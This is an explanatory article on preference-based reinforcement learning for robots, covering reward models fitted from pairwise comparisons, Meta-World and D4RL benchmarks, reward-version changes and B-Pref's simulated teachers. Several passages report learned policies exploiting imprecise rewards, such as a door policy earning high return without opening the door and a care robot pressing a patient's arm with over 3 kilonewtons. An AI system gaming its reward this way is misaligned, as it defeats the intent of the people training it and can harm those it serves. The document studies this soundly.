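# Learning from human preferences in robotics: how query efficiency is measured

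## How does a robot learn a task from comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a robot a task without requiring anyone to define good performance in code. A person watches two short clips of the robot's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour the person will prefer, and the robot practises until the network gives its behaviour a high score. Researchers have trained simulated robots this way to walk, do backflips and open drawers, and more recently real robot arms to fold shorts and set a table.

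Each choice takes up a person's time, so researchers compare methods by their query efficiency, meaning how well a robot performs after a given number of questions. They mostly measure it in simulation, where a program answers in place of the person. How to interpret the result depends on how the learning algorithm uses the answers.

### Why the reward is hard to write

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error using a numerical reward, which someone has to supply. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives the example of a robot learning to open a door. The simplest reward is given only once the door is open, but an untrained robot almost never opens it by accident, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A denser reward also credits partial progress, such as a hand near the handle or a wider door angle. The designer then has to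 combine these measures into one number, and if the weights are wrong, the robot can get more reward for hovering beside the handle than for opening the door. Outside a simulator, measuring progress also takes equipment. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) mentions accelerometers for detecting that a door has opened and thermal cameras for detecting pouring.

Experts get rewards wrong too. Meta-World, a widely used suite of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, came with hand-written rewards. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that on some tasks no amount of optimising the original reward produced a high success rate, and that the developers later wrote new rewards for all 50 tasks.

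Language models have since taken over part of this work by writing reward code from a task description. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that these rewards typically far surpass the ones people write. The process is still trial and error. In one documented run, a language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and training on them gave success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. A high score also doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour. A simulated care robot did well on the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

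A robot can also learn from demonstrations, but someone has to be able to perform the task. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, note that robots with many joints are often too difficult to operate by hand. Even in driving, where control is easy, demonstrations may not show what people want, because they generally prefer a car that drives more timidly than they do. With comparisons, someone who could never steer a one-legged robot through a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one. They also don't have to score either attempt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

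If one clip is faster and the other safer, "which is better?" has no clear answer. Much of the field still asks for a single overall verdict, but in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue that this merges judgements that people would rather keep apart. They collect separate answers for speed, safety and any other criterion the annotator names.

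### The training loop

At each time step the agent receives a *state*, a list of numbers describing the situation. In Meta-World the state has 39 numbers, covering the gripper, the objects and the goal. The agent responds with an *action*, which in Meta-World has four numbers, three for where to move the gripper and one for the fingers. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and a *segment* is a shorter stretch of its states and actions, which a person sees as a video clip of a second or two. A *reward* is a number attached to a state and an action, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode or a segment. A *query* is one request to compare two segments.

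Training then goes round the following loop.

1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy and stores what happens.
2. The algorithm picks pairs of segments from that experience. It can pick at random or look for informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models at once and asked about the pairs on which their predictions differed most.
3. A teacher answers each query: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or it is impossible to say. In most robotics studies the teacher is a program that looks up the benchmark's own hidden reward function, the ground-truth reward, a habit that *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) puts down to cost.
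4. The algorithm refits the *reward model*, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a predicted reward, so that it agrees with the answers collected so far.
5. Reinforcement learning improves the policy, with the predicted reward in place of a hand-written one. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

Step 4 makes the method practical. Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could rate. The reward model extrapolates from the clips a person judged to the rest of the agent's behaviour. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Some recent methods drop the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, as *OHP-RL* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work.

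For step 5, most methods in this literature use soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a critic and an actor on stored past experience. The critic estimates the return an action will lead to, and the actor (the policy) learns to choose actions with high estimated returns while staying random enough to keep exploring. Because SAC reuses old experience, it needs fewer trials than algorithms that discard experience after each update. Benchmarks usually use SAC trained on the ground-truth reward as the upper reference.

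### From answers to rewards

A teacher gives verdicts on whole segments, while the reward model has to output a number for every single step. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, connects the two. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the predicted return of segment $\sigma$, that is, the sum of $\hat r$ over its steps. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 is

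$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one behavior to another depends only on the gap between their predicted returns, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Predicted returns of 6 and 5 give a probability of e^6 / (e^6 + e^5), or 403 / (403 + 148), which is 73%. Returns of 106 and 105 give the same probability. Because comparisons can't determine the reward's zero point, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on them.

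Fitting the model means adjusting its weights until the predicted probabilities match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all answered queries:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

The pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ records the answer as (1, 0) if the teacher preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) also uses this convention for ties in its benchmark. Differentiating the loss shows that each answer pushes the first segment's predicted return by $\mu_1 - P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)$, the answer minus the prediction, and pushes the second segment's by the same amount in the opposite direction. With predicted returns of 6 and 5, the possible answers give the following pushes (the actual change also depends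 on the learning rate).

| Teacher's answer | Loss | Push on the first return (now 6) | Push on the second return (now 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0.31 | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| Second is better | 1.31 | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Equal | 0.81 | −0.23 | +0.23 |
| Cannot tell | query discarded | none | none |

An answer that agrees with the model's prediction slightly widens the gap between the two returns. An answer that contradicts the prediction narrows the gap, in this example with an update 2.7 times as large. A tie also narrows the gap, because the model had predicted a preference.

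By the same arithmetic, a mistaken answer can change the model a lot, because a slip of the finger looks just like a surprising preference. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the predicted 73% to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%. An answer that contradicts a near-certain prediction then barely changes the model, because under this assumption the answer is probably an error.

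The push also applies equally to every step of a segment. If a segment wins because the gripper closed on the handle in the last half second, the aimless motion before that gets the same credit. One comparison can't separate the two. Other comparisons, in which aimless motion appears without the grasp, are needed to bring the predicted reward for that motion back down. Shorter segments would make the credit more precise, but they provide less context. Christiano and colleagues would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same result with single frames.

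### Online and offline learning

The loop above is *online*, meaning the queries come from behaviour the agent produces while it learns. In *offline* learning, the teacher compares clips from a fixed dataset, and the algorithm then trains a policy from that data without further queries.

The timing of the questions matters because a policy in training drifts away from the behaviour people have judged. Early clips of a robot arm might show only flailing near a table. A reward model fitted to such clips may rank flailing quite well but have no basis for scoring a firm grasp, and training will still push the policy towards whatever behaviour has the highest predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the questions are asked at the start of training, and it worked poorly. The agent went on acting afterwards, so only the answers were collected offline. In the video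 game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

In online learning, the reward changes each time the model is refitted, so the rewards stored with old experience go out of date. This is a problem for algorithms like SAC, which rely on old experience. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these need much more of it. Lee and colleagues kept SAC in *PEBBLE* and recomputed all stored rewards after every refit.

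Each trial on a physical robot takes time, so the choice between online and offline training is partly practical. Torne and colleagues describe their method as suitable for both. Offline, they train the policy once on an existing set of recordings. Online, they run the new policy, collect preferences on the new recordings and train again.

### Where the method came from

This type of query goes back to *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012). Its algorithm showed an expert two short runs that began in the same state and asked which was closer to the behaviour the expert had in mind. The short runs were new, as related work had asked experts to judge much longer ones. The algorithm kept a probability distribution over the policies the expert might have in mind, built from hand-coded features, and updated it after each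 answer. It did not use a neural reward model. In the tests, the expert was a program with a known target policy, and the tasks were four standard control problems, including riding a simulated bicycle.

Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks in 2017. They dropped the requirement that both segments start from the same state, which is impractical in most settings outside a simulator, and replaced the hand-coded features with a network that learns its own. With 700 answers per task, their agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder, and the researchers used 5,500 answers for those. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 queries and less than an hour of a person's time.

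### One bit at a time

Those 700 answers were enough for tasks that suited the method, where the true rewards were simple formulas (quadratic at most) in the robot's positions and velocities. Opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole takes a sequence of different movements and far more queries.

Part of the reason is that each answer contains little information. As Bıyık and colleagues point out, a choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. In the example above, the model already gave the first segment 73%, so the answer carries at most 0.84 bits. If the model had been 99% sure, and rightly so, the answer would carry 0.08 bits.

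The reward network that learns from these answers is large. In *PEBBLE*, it has three hidden layers of 256 units, or about 143,000 adjustable weights when the input is Meta-World's 39 state numbers and four action numbers. Neural networks routinely generalise from fewer examples than they have weights, and 700 answers were enough for the smaller reward network of Christiano and colleagues, which had over 4,000 weights. But a flexible model can fit the same few hundred answers with many different reward functions, most of which will be wrong in some states the policy hasn't yet visited. Earlier work often avoided this by assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features. This takes far fewer answers but fails when the features can't express what the person wants.

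The early deep methods were flexible but needed many queries. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues allowed 2,500 to 10,000 queries for four of the easier Meta-World tasks, such as opening a window or pressing a button, and 25,000 to 50,000 for opening a drawer and for sweeping an object into a hole. Hejna and Sadigh wrote that such methods need thousands to tens of thousands of queries, which they called far too onerous for real people. In the *PEBBLE* manipulation experiments, a program answered the queries instead of a person.

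## What do Meta-World and the other test suites measure, and when do their scores mislead?

A program can answer queries only if someone has already written a reward for the task. Researchers therefore test preference learning on ready-made suites of simulated tasks, which supply the simulator, the reward and sometimes a test of success. For robot arms, they usually use Meta-World, which Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) designed for studying robots that learn many tasks at once or adapt quickly to new ones. Preference researchers instead usually take a handful of its tasks and train a separate policy on each.

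### Inside Meta-World

All 50 Meta-World tasks use the same simulated arm, a Sawyer, at a table with everyday objects. The tasks include opening a window, hammering in a nail, putting a peg in a hole and sliding a plate into a cabinet. Most combine reaching, pushing and grasping. The positions of the objects or the goal vary, so a policy can't succeed by memorising one sequence of movements.

Of the 39 numbers in the state, 18 give the current position of the gripper, how far it is open, and the current position and orientation of up to two objects. Another 18 give the same measurements from the previous step, so that the policy can infer motion. The last three give the position of the goal. If a task has only one object, the values for the second are set to zero.

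This makes the problem much easier than it would be on a real robot, which has to estimate where the drawer is from camera images. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and list camera images as a future extension. In most Meta-World results in preference learning, the robot is given the exact position of everything and only has to learn what to do.

Each task has a dense reward between 0 and 10 per step, where 10 means solved. To check that the tasks were learnable, Yu and colleagues trained SAC on each one separately and found that it could learn all 50 "to some degree". They also gave every task a yes-or-no success test, because the size of the reward doesn't directly show whether a policy has succeeded. The test is usually whether the object is within a set distance of its goal, such as 2 cm for pressing a button from above or 12 cm for pushing an object with a stick.

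### Opening a drawer, step by step

The reward for opening a drawer is the sum of two scores, each worth up to 5 points. One depends on how far the drawer handle is from its target position, and the other on how far the gripper is from the handle. Both use the same formula for a distance $d$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{5}{1 + 9\left(\frac{d-b}{m}\right)^2} \quad \text{if } d > b, \text{ and } 5 \text{ otherwise}$$

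Here $b$ is the largest distance that still earns the full score, and $m$ is a margin that sets how quickly the score falls beyond that distance. (This is the standard form of the function. The paper's version has a misprint in a denominator that would make some rewards negative.) For the drawer, $b$ is 2 cm and $m$ is 20 cm. For the gripper, $b$ is 1 cm and $m$ is its starting distance from the handle, with horizontal misalignment counting three times as much as vertical.

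Suppose the handle has to travel 20 cm. The reward then develops as follows.

| Moment | Gripper score | Drawer score | Reward | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: drawer shut, gripper away from it | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | no |
| Gripper on the handle, drawer still shut | 5.0 | 0.6 | 5.6 | no |
| Drawer half open, 10 cm to go | 5.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | no |
| 5 cm to go | 5.0 | 4.2 | 9.2 | no |
| Just under 3 cm to go | 5.0 | 4.9 | 9.9 | yes |
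| 2 cm to go or less | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | yes |

In preference learning, the simulated teacher adds up these rewards over each clip and reports only which clip has the higher total. Researchers use the success test only to grade the finished policy, not to train it.

### Three other suites

The DeepMind Control Suite mostly consists of tasks in which a simulated body has to move, such as a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a humanoid. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the return, or total reward, for a full episode of 1,000 steps is at most 1,000. Papers report this return because the suite has no separate success test, which makes it harder to tell what a score means. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained policies offline on the suite's own rewards and got a return of 840 for walking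 with the two-legged walker but only 158 for hopping on one leg.

D4RL is a collection of recorded datasets for offline learning. Its best-known tasks are HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, and Hopper, a single leg that hops forwards. Other tasks include moving a ball through a maze, operating a robot arm in a kitchen, and controlling traffic. The locomotion datasets come in several grades. "Random" data comes from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one, and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" data records everything an agent did while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" data combines medium and expert data.

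Robomimic contains demonstrations by people who remotely operated a simulated arm for tasks such as lifting a cube or moving a can. Some of its datasets come from one skilled operator and others from several people of varying skill. Its usual reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A simulated teacher that compares clips by their total reward can't rank two clips that both stop short of success, even if the gripper is holding the can in only one of them.

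### The choice of tasks

Most preference-learning papers use only a fraction of Meta-World's 50 tasks, and the selection varies. *B-Pref*, the benchmark of simulated teachers by Lee and colleagues, uses two. Choi and colleagues use nine, spread over two sets of recordings. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses the same six tasks as contrastive preference learning, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. Neither method uses a reward model.

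| Study | Learning | Meta-World tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *B-Pref* (2021) | online | press a button, sweep an object into a hole |
| Contrastive preference learning (2023) | offline | move an object between bins, press a button, open a door, open a drawer, slide a plate, sweep an object into a hole |
| Choi and colleagues, replay data | offline | press a button from above, the same with a wall in the way, close a box, turn a dial, sweep an object off the table, sweep an object into a hole, open a drawer, pull a lever |
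| Choi and colleagues, expert data | offline | close a box, sweep an object off the table, hammer in a nail |
| Cho and colleagues | offline | the same six as contrastive preference learning |
| Cho and colleagues | online | the same six without the bins |

Sweeping an object into a hole is the only task that appears in all four studies. Tasks with similar names can also differ. For example, Meta-World has separate tasks for pressing a button from the front and from above, each with and without a wall in the way.

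The choice of tasks matters because they differ so much in difficulty. Choi and colleagues tested the standard offline method, a reward model fitted to 500 separate comparisons, on their eight replay tasks. Its success rate averaged 40% overall, 70% on the four tasks where it did best, and 11% on the other four. The same method would look fairly reliable or like a failure depending on which four tasks a paper used.

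The ranking of methods also changes from task to task. Four of the methods compared scored between 94% and 100% on opening a drawer, too close together to rank them on that task. On sweeping an object off the table, choosing queries by ensemble disagreement (the spread of predictions among several reward models) scored 94%, while the new method of Choi and colleagues scored 78%. On closing a box, ensemble disagreement scored 5% and the new method scored 52%.

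Offline scores on the same task may not be comparable, because each team may record its own data. Cho and colleagues ran contrastive preference learning on new recordings of the six tasks. The method scored 23% on moving objects between bins, where its developers had reported 80%. Its score fell from 80% to 29% on opening a door but rose from 25% to 64% on pressing a button. Both teams recorded partly trained policies that succeeded about half the time, but the developers cut each recording off after the robot succeeded, while Cho and colleagues kept the rest. Cho and colleagues also warn that their preference labels may be noisier. When they ran the method on the original recordings, they roughly matched the published scores on most tasks, so the new data and labels probably account for most of the difference.

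Papers also calculate their scores differently. Choi and colleagues average the scores of the last five policies from each training run, while Cho and colleagues report the highest average reached during training. Reporting the highest average gives a higher score whenever performance peaks and then declines.

A claim that one method needs half as many queries as another is much more convincing when the same team ran both on the same tasks and data, because combining numbers from separate papers can give almost any answer.

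### Two rewards under one name

The reward can also change between papers. Meta-World's developers wrote their original rewards, V1, by adapting the reward for picking up an object and placing it somewhere. On that task, V1 starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success. Its replacement, V2, uses the 0 to 10 scale described above. McLean and colleagues found that nobody had documented the change and that papers went on to compare scores from the two versions as if they came from one benchmark.

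To measure the effect, they reran several published algorithms under both versions, training each on ten tasks at once. The figures below are success rates in per cent.

| Algorithm | In a published comparison | Rerun on V1 | Rerun on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published comparison, MOORE beat soft modularization by 17 percentage points. With the V2 reward, soft modularization scored slightly higher than MOORE. Soft modularization's published score almost exactly matches its score with the V1 reward, so it seems to have lost mainly because it had the harder reward.

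McLean and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the returns, which varies widely from task to task under V1. These algorithms train one critic to predict returns for all tasks, and its errors were much smaller under V2. In meta-learning, a robot practises on some tasks so that it can adapt quickly to others. One of the two meta-learning algorithms did equally well with both versions, but the other did much worse with V1, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input.

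They kept both rewards in the software, let users select one explicitly, and rejected the idea of adding a third version. They also ask researchers to state which version they used and to rerun competing methods instead of copying numbers from earlier papers.

They did not test preference learning, and their explanation mostly doesn't apply to it. Preference researchers usually train on one task at a time, so larger rewards from other tasks can't dominate training. A simulated teacher that picks the higher total reward is also unaffected by scale, so it would give the same answers if V2 were V1 divided by 120.

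But V2 is a different formula, and it can rank two clips differently. The version also affects how often teachers that allow ties declare one. The teacher in Choi and colleagues calls two 25-step clips equal if their totals differ by less than 12.5, out of a possible 250. On V1, where a single successful step can be worth 1,200, the same rule would produce hardly any ties between a clip that shows success and one that doesn't. The SAC upper reference also depends on the version. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence about preference learning, but the advice to state the version still applies, because otherwise a reader doesn't know which teacher answered the queries.

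### High return without success

Cho and colleagues found that a policy can earn a high return on a door-opening task yet often fail to open the door. Their method earned the highest return of the four they compared, but its success rate ranged from 26% to 49% across four datasets. A method that first learns a reward model succeeded more often on every dataset, with rates from 32% to 59%. Cho and colleagues concluded that the task's reward is imprecise enough for a policy to exploit.

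This is a side observation on one task, with four training runs per method, and the paper doesn't describe what the robot did instead of opening the door properly. But the drawer formula shows how easily a failed episode can outscore a successful one. A robot that quickly pulls the drawer to within 5 cm of the target and holds it there for the rest of a 500-step episode earns 9.2 points per step, or about 4,500 in total, but fails. A robot that wanders for 250 steps before it finds the handle and opens the drawer completely earns about 2,800 and succeeds.

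The simulated teacher has the same flaw. For example, it might compare two 25-step clips. In one, the gripper rests on the handle of a closed drawer, which earns 5.6 points per step and 140 in total. In the other, the drawer is fully open and the gripper has moved back to its starting distance, which earns 5.5 per step and 138 in total. An oracle teacher always prefers the higher total, so it picks the closed drawer, though few people who wanted the drawer open would do the same.

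A low success rate in preference learning can therefore have two causes. The method may have failed to learn the teacher's preferences, or it may have learned them well from a teacher with a poor reward. Reporting the return alongside the success rate helps to tell these apart. If both are low, the learning failed, but if the return is high and the success rate is low, the benchmark's reward is more likely the cause.

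The mismatch also means that training on the ground-truth reward doesn't set an upper limit on success. On a task that involved pressing a button with a wall in the way, Choi and colleagues got a success rate of 56% with the ground-truth reward and 79% with a reward learned from 500 simulated answers. The answers came from the ground-truth reward, so the learned reward can't have contained any extra knowledge of the task, but it may have been easier to optimise. A score of "110% of the ground truth" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method has captured the task better than the ground-truth reward does.

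### Datasets that need no reward

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested how much the reward matters in offline learning by erasing the reward information in 17 D4RL datasets. In one version they set every reward to zero, and in another they replaced every reward with the dataset's average. They then trained policies as usual and measured the policies' return on the real reward. The table gives some of their results, averaged over three runs, with the return of a random policy for comparison.

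| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4138.2 | 3934.7 | 3830.2 | −285.8 |
| Traffic merging, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |
| Maze, medium size | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

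On the medium HalfCheetah data, a policy trained with no reward information got about 95% of the return of one trained on the true reward. On both Hopper datasets in the table, policies trained on a constant reward did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. In the maze, however, policies trained on useless rewards did worse than random movement.

Shin and colleagues measure how much is lost on each dataset without the true reward. They divide the gap in score between the true reward and the best of the three uninformative alternatives by the gap between the true reward and the worst of them. The loss was 86% for the medium maze and 5% for HalfCheetah's medium-replay data. Excluding the three kitchen datasets, it was below 12% for ten of the remaining 14, including five where it was zero.

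Some of these zeros are weak evidence. On HalfCheetah's expert data, training with the true reward gave a return of only 468, compared with 4,096 on the medium data. The algorithm evidently did badly on the expert data whatever the reward, so that test can't show that the reward was unnecessary. The medium and medium-replay results are stronger evidence, because the policies trained on those datasets were far better than random.

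#### Why useless rewards work

An offline algorithm can't try an action to see what happens. If it overestimates the value of an action that isn't in the data, nothing will correct the mistake. Most offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic about such actions and stay close to the recorded behaviour.

The algorithm behind the table, advantage-weighted regression, does this by imitating the recorded actions. It gives more weight to actions with a higher *advantage*, meaning that they led to a better return than is usual from that state. Shin and colleagues prove that if all rewards are zero, all advantages are zero, so every action gets the same weight and the algorithm copies the data. If the data comes from a reasonably good runner, the copy will run reasonably well. In the maze data, the ball travels to one randomly chosen place after another, so a copy of that behaviour isn't trained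 to stop at the goal.

Imitation is only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that on many benchmark datasets, offline learning produced good and safe policies even when they reversed the sign of the true rewards, so that good behaviour earned the least. They attribute this to the long-term effect of pessimism, which makes the agent avoid both unfamiliar actions and any action that might lead to unfamiliar situations later. For example, if the recordings of a hopping robot stop whenever it falls over, the agent can stay within the data only by keeping the robot upright, whatever the reward is. They also prove that under certain conditions on the data, an agent can learn near-optimal behaviour from any reward in a broad class, even if the true reward isn't in that class.

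Online learning lacks this protection, because the agent can explore unfamiliar states and collect whatever reward it finds there. The problem therefore mainly affects offline studies, where it is serious. If a policy reaches 95% of the reference score with zero queries, reaching 97% with 500 queries shows almost nothing about the value of those queries.

The query experiments of Shin and colleagues support this. They compared five ways of choosing which clips to ask about, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. On HalfCheetah's medium data, all five scored between 94 and 103. On the medium maze, they ranged from 44 to 86, with ensemble disagreement scoring highest. A researcher who used only the HalfCheetah data could have concluded that the way queries are chosen makes no difference.

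#### Better datasets

Shin and colleagues propose keeping only datasets where removing the reward lowers the score by at least about 20%. Five of their 17 passed: the two mazes, the traffic-merging data, HalfCheetah's random data and one of the kitchen datasets. The kitchen choice looks doubtful because its printed scores are the same for the true reward and for a reward of all zeros, and the drop reported for another kitchen dataset doesn't follow from their formula.

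They also designed new tasks in which copying the data can't succeed, because the recordings never show the complete behaviour. In one, a ball has to circle a maze anticlockwise, but the data contains only trips between random points. In another, a cart has to balance a pole or swing it round like a windmill, and the data comes from random movements. The pole stayed balanced for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the recordings and 111 under the learned policy. For anticlockwise swinging, the average rose from 72 steps to 190. These tasks test what the answers add to the data, but for some of the maze shapes the only evidence of success is a picture of the ball's path.

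Choi and colleagues point out that earlier datasets of this kind were tested with 100 queries or fewer. They built new ones from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite for tests with 500, 1,000 or more queries. For the replay data, they trained SAC on the true reward and stored everything it did until it succeeded about half the time. They checked its progress only every 50,000 steps, so the final success rate ranged from 32% to 78%. The recordings contain clumsy early attempts as well as competent ones, and an algorithm needs a reward to determine which to imitate.

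The expert data contains 600 attempts. Meta-World's own expert program made 100 of them on the target task and 100 on a different task. Another 200 show random movement, and the last 200 come from a policy that follows the expert only half the time. All the actions include added random noise.

They then ran the same check as Li and colleagues, with zero, random and reversed rewards. Reversed rewards gave success rates below 3% on all the replay tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over six runs, for zero rewards and for the standard preference method with 500 simulated answers.

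| Replay task | True reward | Zero reward | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 |
| Sweep an object off the table | 98.3 | 0.2 | 79.8 |
| Pull a lever | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Turn a dial | 75.4 | 16.1 | 50.2 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| Close a box | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Press a button from above | 88.3 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| The same with a wall in the way | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

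The gap between the first two columns is large on every task, so scores on these datasets depend on the reward, which is often not true of D4RL's locomotion data. In the last column, the 25% success rate at sweeping an object into a hole is no better than the robot achieves with no reward, so it isn't evidence of partial learning. On three of the eight tasks, 500 answers were no better than none, and 1,000 barely helped.

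The answers were still useful. Choi and colleagues had trained the reward model for 300 passes over the data. When they trained it for 5,000 passes on the same 500 answers, success rose from 25% to 36% on sweeping into the hole, from 10% to 33% on pressing the button from above, and from almost zero to 25% with the wall in the way.

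## How does a simulated teacher answer, and which human errors does it imitate?

In the tests described so far, the simulated teachers always answered correctly according to their own reward. But people sometimes press the wrong key, forget how a clip began or can't choose between two clips. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues wrote a program that imitates several of these errors, and many later studies use it to test how well a method works when answers are imperfect.

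### Why programs replaced people

Comparing methods takes more answers than people can reasonably give. Lee and colleagues used four tasks and six kinds of simulated teacher, with ten training runs for each combination. On the two Meta-World tasks alone, one method with a budget of 20,000 queries per run could need 2.4 million answers. At three seconds each, people would need 2,000 hours to give them, and a researcher who then changed one setting would need a new set. A simulated teacher answers instantly, and any laboratory can run the same one.

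A simulated teacher answers from a known reward function, so researchers can calculate the robot's true return, count the teacher's wrong answers and set its error rate. Nobody has access to a person's reward function, so when a robot trained by a person does badly, it is hard to tell whether the person's answers were wrong or the method learned badly from good ones.

### The steps behind an answer

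For each query, the program in *B-Pref* adds up the ground-truth rewards of both segments and then goes through four steps.

1. If both totals are below a skip threshold, it discards the query, as a person might if neither clip shows anything worth judging.
2. If the totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it answers that the segments are equal.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, with odds that depend on how far apart the segments are.
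4. With a fixed probability, it reverses that preference, to imitate a slip.

The odds in step 3 come from the Bradley-Terry formula, with the true reward in place of the predicted one and two extra parameters:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[G(A) - G(B)]\right)}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the segment and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The *rationality constant* $\beta$ sets how random the teacher's choices are. When $\beta$ is zero, the teacher picks either segment with equal probability. As $\beta$ grows towards infinity, the probability that it picks the segment with the higher $G$ approaches 1. The *discount* $\gamma$ sets how short-sighted the teacher is. The last step has a weight of 1, the step before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. With a discount of 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step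 segment have 65% of the total weight, and the first step has less than a hundredth of the last step's weight.

The six standard teachers are the oracle and five variations, each with one setting changed. Suppose the robot does something good at the start of segment A, for rewards of 6, 0 and 0, and something almost as good at the end of segment B, for rewards of 0, 0 and 5.

| Teacher | Setting changed from the oracle | Calculation | Answer |
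|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | 6 is more than 5 | A |
| Myopic | discount of 0.9 | 6 × 0.81 = 4.86, less than 5 | B |
| Random | rationality of 1 | 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 73% | A 73% of the time, B 27% |
| Mistake | 10% chance of reversal | 6 is more than 5, then a possible slip | A 90% of the time, B 10% |
| Equal | tie threshold, here 2 | 6 − 5 = 1, less than 2 | tie |
| Skip | skip threshold, here 7 | 6 and 5 are both less than 7 | query discarded |

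The random teacher goes by the name "Stoc" in the paper and "Noisy" in the code of Lee and colleagues.

The thresholds of 2 and 7 are only examples. Reward scales differ between tasks, so Lee and colleagues set both thresholds to a tenth of the average return that the current policy earns over the length of a segment. The same two clips can therefore get different answers at different points in training. If the policy averages 5, both thresholds are 0.5, and the equal and skip teachers both choose A. At an average of 20, the thresholds are 2, so the equal teacher declares a tie but the skip teacher still chooses A. The skip teacher discards this pair only once the average passes 60.

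Ties can also hide a flaw in the reward. In the earlier drawer example, the oracle preferred a gripper resting on a closed drawer to a fully open drawer, by 140 points to 138. A robot that never moves earns about 27 points per segment on that task, which already gives a tie threshold of 2.7. The two clips differ by only 2 points, so the equal teacher would call them equal. That answer is still wrong, but it does less damage than preferring the closed drawer.

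### The same teacher on a different reward scale

The mistake teacher answers 10% of queries incorrectly, regardless of what the two segments contain. The random teacher's error rate depends on the difference in return between the segments.

| Gap in return | Chance that the random teacher picks the worse segment |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

Multiplying all the rewards in the example by ten would make the returns 60 and 50 and reduce the error rate from 27% to about one in 22,000. The task and the oracle's answers would stay the same.

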